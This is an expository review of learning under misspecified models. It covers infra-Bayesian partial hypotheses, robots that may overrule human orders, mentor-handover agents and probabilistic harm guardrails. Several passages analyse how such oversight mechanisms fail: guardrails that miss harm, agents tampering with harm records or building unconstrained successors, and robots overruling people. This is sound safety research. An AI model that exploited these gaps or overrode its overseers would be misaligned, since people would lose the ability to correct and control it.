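Bob could also escape by adopting a hypothesis in which the right answer depends on his guess, but the post describes this as an odd view of cause and effect. Refusing isn't always Ingrid's best option, because her worst case depends on whether Omega can predict her answer. If she chose her answer by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain 0.05 on average.

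*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that the full theory is more general than credal sets. Each distribution can have its own constant, which the agent adds to the expected payoff before it looks for the worst case. Hansen and Sargent's criterion has the same form, since the opponent's penalty for choosing a distribution is also a constant added to the expected payoff.

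### Why a partial description can be enough

The repeating coin shows what an agent can gain by describing only part of the world. Before each toss, the agent can bet 1 on heads or tails at even odds, or stay out. An agent whose hypothesis class contains every possible bias of the coin bets on whichever side has come up more often so far. In every block of tails, tails, heads, heads, it stays out of the first toss because the sides are level, wins the second, and loses the next two, for a net loss of 1.

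An agent could instead have the hypothesis that every even-numbered toss matches the toss before it, with no restriction on the odd-numbered tosses. For any bet on an odd-numbered toss, the set contains a distribution under which that bet is certain to lose, so the agent doesn't bet. It bets on every even-numbered toss and wins, earning 2 every four tosses, half of what it would earn if it knew the whole pattern. It would earn just as much if the odd-numbered tosses came from a process too complicated for it to model, or from an opponent who had studied its habits.

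An agent often can't describe the world completely. A complete description would have to predict the agent's own computer and any other agents that may be modeling it, so it would be more complicated than the agent itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* quotes Kosoy's complaint that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An infra-Bayesian agent can leave the complicated parts unspecified and still have a true hypothesis about the rest.

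A commenter on the post doubts that complexity is the obstacle, because an agent can sometimes identify a hypothesis it could never compute. Suppose a box takes any network and returns either the size of the largest group in which everyone is connected to everyone else or the size of the largest group in which nobody is connected. Both numbers are very hard to compute for large networks. But an agent can find out which one the box returns by giving it a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else, since the box then returns either the size of the whole network or 1. Someone replied that the example works but that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that they can write down, that an agent can learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right for an agent in the physical world, although the example shows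 that complexity alone doesn't make a hypothesis useless.

### What the learning guarantees require

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove that an agent can learn which of its partial hypotheses to rely on. In each round, the agent chooses an action, sees an outcome and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ gives a set of distributions over outcomes for each action. The world can pick any member of the set in each round, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Write $V(M)$ for the best average reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew that $M$ was true. Its regret after $T$ rounds is

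$$\text{regret}=T\times V(M)-\text{expected total reward}$$

in the worst case that $M$ allows. Appel and Kosoy give conditions under which the regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the agent's average reward eventually reaches $V(M)$ or more. In two important cases it grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, so the average shortfall falls to a tenth when the agent has a hundred times as much experience.

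One example is a robot that cooks and cleans around people. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well the objects it handles, but people's behavior may depend on what the robot did before, so a set of distributions describes people better.

The agent learns by running an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some money, and the agent chooses the market's forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecast is often far outside the set of a true hypothesis, that hypothesis's bettor makes a reliable profit. But the bettor can't win more than the total wealth, so the forecast can't be badly wrong for long. An extra bettor wins when the forecast reward is too high, because a true hypothesis may be too vague to correct this error. For example, a hypothesis that implies only that an action earns at least 0.7 is compatible with a forecast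 of 0.9, even if the action always earns 0.8.

The guarantee requires at least one hypothesis in the class to be true, meaning that the world always stays within that hypothesis's set. The class also can't be too large, though the bound on the forecast's errors grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Finally, the agent's actions must let it either earn a good reward or find out which hypotheses are wrong.

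A true partial hypothesis is much easier to find than a true complete one, but the agent's class may still contain neither. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a coin that gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. An agent that always bet on a repeat of the last toss would lose only 9 of its first 1,022 bets. Yet the hypothesis that each toss has at least a 90% chance of repeating the last one is false, because at the end of each block the chance is zero. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an agent that has only this hypothesis, even though the agent would do well by relying on it.

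A set wide enough to be safe from refutation may give a worthless guarantee. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. Appel and Kosoy's result partly solves this problem, because the agent can include sets of several widths. For example, it could have separate hypotheses that the chance of heads is always at least 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The agent eventually earns about as much as the most favorable true hypothesis guarantees, so its designer doesn't have to choose the right width in advance, but does still have to choose what the sets describe.

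Computation is another obstacle. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve similar regret in one of their main cases. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares their problem with a related one in which the learner knows the credal set from the start instead of having to learn it. The related problem has efficient solutions under some conditions.

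Worst-case rules work best in these examples because the agent can guarantee itself zero by staying out, declining the ticket or refusing the bet. A self-driving car at speed, another of Appel and Kosoy's examples, has no such option. If its hypotheses allow a fatal crash whatever it does, every action has the same worst case, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer braking to accelerating. The car needs a fallback that somebody trusts on other grounds, such as giving control to a human driver.

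## Safe fallback policies in learning agents

An agent with a trusted fallback policy also needs a signal that something is wrong and a trigger, which is the level of the signal at which it switches to the fallback. Between 2017 and 2020, roboticists tried simple versions of this on robots that learn what people want or predict where people will walk. More recent work proves guarantees for much more general agents, some of which no computer could run exactly.

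### Orders that a robot can't explain

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that is able to disobey. In each round, a person orders it to take one of several actions. Each action $a$ has a list of features $\phi(a)$, such as the strength and sweetness of a cup of coffee, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them, $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$. She knows the weights $\theta$, but the robot has to infer them from her orders. She makes mistakes, although she orders an action more often the better it is for her:

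$$P(\text{order } a)\;\propto\;e^{\,\theta\cdot\phi(a)/s}$$

The number $s$ measures how erratic she is. If this model is right, a robot that acts on its posterior mean of the weights does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can learn to overrule her mistakes. Always obeying is the best policy only if she never makes mistakes.

This changes if the robot lacks a feature that she cares about. Suppose she can have zero, one or two spoons of sugar in her coffee, and the robot assumes that her liking for it rises or falls in proportion to the sugar. Whatever weight the robot gives sugar, one spoon is never better than both zero and two, so it has no reason to serve one spoon, however often she asks for it. Milli and colleagues simulated a person with ten features and ten possible actions per round. A robot that lacked some of the features could do worse than one that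 always obeyed, but a robot with extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. Extra inputs did make things worse in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, but there the false assumption was about the noise.

The robot can test itself for missing features. It begins in the fallback, obeying every order for a trial period. For each order, it also works out which weights would best explain that order alone, and checks whether the ordered action is best under those weights. Milli and colleagues prove that it is whenever any weights make it the best action. A robot with the right features should therefore pass nearly every time. A robot that fails on more than a small share of the orders keeps obeying permanently. With a trial of ten orders, the robot that tested itself did better than an untested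 one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

However, the test can fail to detect missing features when the robot already has many. With ten actions and one feature, the robot can explain only two of the ten possible orders, those for the actions with the most and the least of that feature. But with nine or more features, almost any action is the best under some weights, so the robot will almost never fail the test. If the person cares about twenty features and the robot has only nine of them, it will pass the test and overrule her. It would be more likely to notice the missing features if it tried to explain several orders with the same weights.

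All of this evidence comes from simulations, and real people may not make mistakes in the way the formula assumes. Researchers are still working out when robots should refuse orders, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) offers a benchmark for studying this.

### Keeping a distance from unpredictable people

A robot can also become cautious gradually. Jaime Fisac and colleagues designed such a robot in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) that this approach models pedestrians as heading for one of several goals by a roughly efficient route. The robot adjusts its confidence in its predictions according to how probable the pedestrians' actual movements were under the model.

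In a simple version, a pedestrian can step forward, left or right, and only a forward step brings her closer to her goal. The probability of each step is proportional to $e^{\beta\times\text{progress}}$, where a forward step counts as one unit of progress. If $\beta=4$, she steps forward 96% of the time and to each side about 2% of the time. If $\beta=0$, all three are equally probable. A low $\beta$ therefore spreads the robot's predictions over more of the pavement, so a robot that avoids everywhere she might be has to keep further away from her.

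The robot can learn $\beta$ by Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.99 in $\beta=4$ and 0.01 in $\beta=0$. She then steps left twice, perhaps to avoid a puddle that is not in the robot's model. The robot's probability that her next step will be to the left rises from 2% to 7% after the first step and to 26% after the second. Its model still doesn't include the puddle, but the robot has stopped relying on her walking straight ahead.

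But if she had first taken 100 steps forward, she would have had to take 38 steps to the side before $\beta=0$ became the more probable value. The robot therefore has to give old observations less weight, or a long uneventful walk will make it slow to react. The fallback can also fail in a crowd, because if the robot thinks that everyone might go anywhere, it may find no path that looks safe, and stopping may put it in somebody's way.

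The robot also has to update its predictions quickly, while people are moving. A successor, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), uses hardware acceleration to speed up the Bayesian calculations.

### Learning less from corrections that don't fit

Bobu and colleagues apply the same idea to a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup. Each hypothesis $\theta$ assigns weights to features of the cup's path, such as its distance from the table, and these weights give every path $x$ a cost $C_\theta(x)$. The robot updates its credences in $\theta$ and $\beta$ together, using

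$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{-\beta C_\theta(x')}}$$

They approximate the sum with 1,500 sample paths. If $\beta=0$, every path is equally probable whatever the person wants, so her demonstration doesn't change the robot's credences in the different $\theta$. In effect, $\beta=0$ is a catch-all hypothesis, and it has a definite likelihood because the designers assume that under it she moves at random.

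The robot switches to a fallback when the most probable $\beta$ falls below a threshold for every $\theta$. Bobu and colleagues suggest different fallbacks for different jobs. A robot carrying something with a person could stop and ask what she wants, while one working on its own near her could ignore the correction and carry on.

In the first study, 12 people guided a robot arm, which held a cup of coffee, from a shelf past a laptop to a table. The robot's hypotheses were about speed, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, a distance that none of the hypotheses covered, the robot had low confidence in every hypothesis.

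From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that she cared about the laptop. The signal failed because a false hypothesis fitted the demonstration well. It can also give a false alarm. According to the robot's cost formula, the best way to keep the cup close to the table was to lower it immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to recognize clearly what people wanted.

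For physical corrections, the robot needs a quicker method. It compares the person's push $u$ with $u^*$, the gentlest push that would have changed its known features in the same way, and estimates

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is how much she minds the effort. If she pushes hard sideways and the cup happens to move slightly closer to the table, $\hat\beta$ is low, because a gentle downward push would have done the same. The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability that its features explain the push, and learns less from the push if this probability is low. To calibrate the conversion, Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to correct particular features, so the researchers knew which pushes the robot's features could explain.

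Another 12 people corrected the robot while it was learning. When a correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, the robot's behavior ended up closer to the target than that of a robot that learned equally from every push ($p=0.001$). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did equally well ($p=0.9991$). In a questionnaire, participants' ratings of unwanted learning differed between the methods ($p=0.0046$), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task did not ($p=0.35$). This is to be expected, because ignoring a correction stops the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person wants. The sample was small, and 10 of the 12 participants had a technical background.

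Milli's robot obeys an order it can't explain, while this one may disregard the correction. A robot can combine these fallbacks by following an instruction now without drawing conclusions from it about what to do later. That is probably the better default near people, because someone who pushes the robot's arm away from a child needs it to move at once, even if the robot's model has no feature that represents children.

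### Errors in the model of the person

These robots assume that people choose roughly what is best for them, with random mistakes. Estimating a person's wants from her behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong the assumed link between wants and behavior can be before the conclusions about her wants are wrong too. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for three standard models of behavior: she always chooses the best action, she chooses better actions more often, or she also values some randomness in her choices. The results depend only on the behavior model, so they apply to every algorithm that uses it.

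Some errors do no harm. If Milli's robot assumes that the person is twice as erratic as she is, the weights that best explain her orders come out twice as large. All the actions then look twice as good or bad as they should, but their ranking doesn't change, so neither does the robot's choice. But the same error can change the choice of a robot that uses the posterior average, because $s$ also determines how much her orders count relative to the prior.

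Other errors are harmful and hard to notice. Suppose someone lets a mug tilt because she wrongly believes it is empty. A robot that assumes she knows what is in the mug will infer that she doesn't mind spills. This hypothesis fits her behavior perfectly, so a robot that bases its confidence on fit will be confident in it. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which false models of behavior caused large errors in the inferred preferences, and better models reduced those errors.

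A robot that tries to learn the behavior model along with a person's wants may be unable to tell from her behavior which combination is right. Someone who always orders tea may like tea and choose well, or hate it and choose badly. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann proved several impossibility results about learning both the wants and the behavior model from one stream of behavior. Even favoring simple explanations always leaves some unsatisfactory ones as candidates.

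### An agent with a lot to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to a mentor, a person or AI policy that its designers trust, when its prospects look bad. The agent's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program can describe, weighted as in Solomonoff's universal mixture. Its actual rewards are always between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses allow for rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long run of high rewards, the agent therefore expects that trying something new could improve its rewards only slightly but might reduce them greatly.

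At each step $t$, it proceeds as follows:

1. If a mentor has taken over for a fixed period, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise the agent calculates $V$, its highest expected average of future rewards, in which each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before. If $V\le-1$, a mentor chooses this action.
3. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, a randomly chosen mentor takes over for $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.
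4. If no mentor is in control, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

If the agent assigns probability $p$ to a permanent disaster, in which all its future rewards are $-L$, then $V$ is at most $1-(L+1)p$. The agent is therefore certain to hand over once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2% when $L=999$.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the share of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor tends to zero, and so does the share on which a mentor is in control. But this can take a very long time. With $\gamma=0.99$, the schedule in step 3 alone still gives mentors control about 70% of the time after a million steps, 26% after a billion and 4% after a trillion.

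This result needs the true environment to have a positive prior $w$. The proof uses the fact that the mixture's probability for any data is at least $w$ times the true probability, as in Massari's argument. This limits how much false pessimism the agent can have over its lifetime, and the expected number of handovers in step 2 is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac1w$$

If describing the true environment takes a 1,000-bit program, then with $L=999$ and $\gamma=0.99$ the limit is about 69 million steps. If $w$ is zero, there is no limit, and the agent may keep calling its mentor forever. It then loses the benefit of its own planning, but it is still as safe as the mentor.

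### A safety proof that doesn't need the truth

Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem doesn't require the true environment to be in the class. Let $E$ be something the agent might do, such as opening a particular valve, and let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes it in the agent's records. By the theorem, if $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where $C$ is a fixed constant, the agent never does $E$ on its own initiative unless a mentor has done it first.

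For any program that has predicted the agent's experience so far, the mixture also contains a copy that makes the same predictions until the agent opens the valve, and then predicts a reward of $-L$ at every step. The copy is longer by about $K(E)$ bits plus a constant, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about $2^{K(E)}$ times a constant. Nobody has opened the valve yet, so the data fit both programs equally well. The agent must therefore keep some minimum credence that opening the valve leads to disaster, and if $L$ is large enough, this stops it from opening the valve.

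The argument holds for any history from any environment, but it requires the agent's class to contain these pessimistic copies of its other hypotheses. A computable approximation of the mixture might leave them out. An agent with only the two coin hypotheses would still expect to profit from betting on heads. Its mentor would never take over, because that depends on the agent expecting low reward, not on how badly its hypotheses fit the data.

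The theorem is also hard to apply. If it takes 100 bits to recognize the valve opening, $L$ has to be at least about $10^{30}$, even ignoring the constant. The agent would then hand over at a one in $10^{30}$ chance of disaster, and the limit on the number of handovers would be far too large to be useful. A smaller $L$ makes the agent more useful but gives it fewer protections. Ebtekar and Cohen call for experiments to test whether a compromise works in practice. They also point out that the agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve something valuable that its mentors can't.

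Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed a similar agent in 2020. Its pessimism comes from considering unfavorable world models, much as the robust criteria assume an unfavorable hypothesis, rather than from stretching the range of rewards. It decides when to ask its mentor for help by Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its credences and acts as if it were true. According to Ebtekar and Cohen, the agent eventually does as well as its one mentor, but there is no guarantee of how quickly. Its safety bound depends on the complexity of the true environment. The bound doesn't cover an environment that none of the agent's programs can describe, because such an environment has no finite complexity in this sense.

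### Cautious but plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) add a guardrail to an agent. Before each action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. The simplest estimate is an average over the available theories, weighted by credence. But this average can be too low if the true theory still has little credence, so they use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

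Suppose three theories make these predictions about an action.

| Theory | Credence | Probability of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.09 | 2% |
| C | 0.01 | 50% |

The average probability of harm is 0.8%. The guardrail instead goes through the theories from highest to lowest credence and keeps each one whose credence is at least $\alpha$ times the total credence of that theory and those above it. With $\alpha=0.05$ it keeps A and B, and its estimate is 2%. With $\alpha=0.005$ it also keeps C, and its estimate is 50%.

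If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail never underestimates the harm. The proof uses the fact that when the true theory produces the data, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the posterior then has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times the prior. If it never does, it always exceeds $\alpha$ and the true theory stays on the list, so the most pessimistic theory on the list predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

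If the true theory has zero prior, no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound for independent observations, which uses the theory with the largest product of credence and harm probability. With enough data, the true theory has the highest credence, so any other theory with a larger product must assign harm a higher probability. They note that when the true theory is missing, the credence goes to the theories nearest to it. The same reasoning then bounds the harm probability under the nearest theory, which may be much lower than the real probability.

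Suppose that the two-coin agent does harm whenever its coin lands tails. Its most pessimistic hypothesis gives tails a probability of 20%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 25% allows every toss, although a fair coin does harm half the time. Lowering $\alpha$ doesn't help, because the list already contains every hypothesis the agent has. When the truth is missing, this guardrail can become unsafe, whereas Golden Handcuffs may perform worse. Bengio and colleagues suggest working with partial theories, which would remove the need for a single correct model of everything. Infra-Bayesian agents use partial hypotheses for a similar reason.

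Someone also has to record the harm. One theory may predict real harm and another only recorded harm. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works, so data can't separate them until it fails. Bengio and colleagues point out that with a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until then. If the theory about real harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

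The guardrails were tested on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions with unknown rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion, which ended the episode. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, which had equal priors. A guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ blocked almost every action, so the agent had few explosions but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as the simple average. For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range.

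### When the fallback is unsafe

In that simulation, the episode ended if the guardrail blocked every action, and the agent lost only its future rewards. Many real systems can't just stop. Suppose a self-driving car that keeps driving has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing if its hypotheses are adequate, and a 1 in 100 chance if they aren't. Handing over to a distracted driver has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a crash. The car should then hand over only if the probability that its hypotheses have failed is above about 19%. To apply this rule, the car needs an estimate of that probability, which the catch-all was supposed to provide but usually can't.

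A mentor may also be safe only in situations she would have got into herself. A driver who never takes a bend too fast can't necessarily save a car that is already doing so when she takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen recognize that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions, which may make it harder for her to avoid harm. They also worry that the agent could build a successor without the same constraints, and that a mentor may be unable to stop the successor by the time she takes over the original agent.

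Mentors also make mistakes. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but Milli and colleagues don't want it to obey a child who switches on manual driving by accident. In Golden Handcuffs, a mentor's mistake can have a lasting effect, because the agent is sure to avoid only things that no mentor has done. Adding a mentor gives the agent more to learn from, but if the new mentor is reckless, the agent is no longer sure to avoid the things she does, even if the other mentors are cautious.

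The switch can also come too late. Someone who suspects a fair coin and bets against the two-coin agent's 0.8 hypothesis typically needs about 14 tosses to multiply her stake by 20. If tails does harm, the agent will have done harm about seven times before this alarm goes off. That may be acceptable if the harm is spilled coffee, but not if it is an explosion. The agent in Golden Handcuffs avoids this delay by judging a new action before taking it. Milli's robot avoids it by obeying at first and acting on its own judgment only after passing a test, so its fallback, obedience, must be good enough to start with.

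A more sensitive alarm reduces the delay but gives more false alarms. Suppose an agent's hypotheses fail on one day in 1,000, and its alarm goes off on 99% of those days and on 1% of the others. Only about 9% of its alarms are then real. A person who has to take over about ten times unnecessarily for each time she is needed will probably pay less attention, which makes the fallback worse when the agent depends on it. A gradual response makes each false alarm less disruptive. A robot that unnecessarily gives a pedestrian an extra metre of space loses a few seconds, and nobody has to take over.
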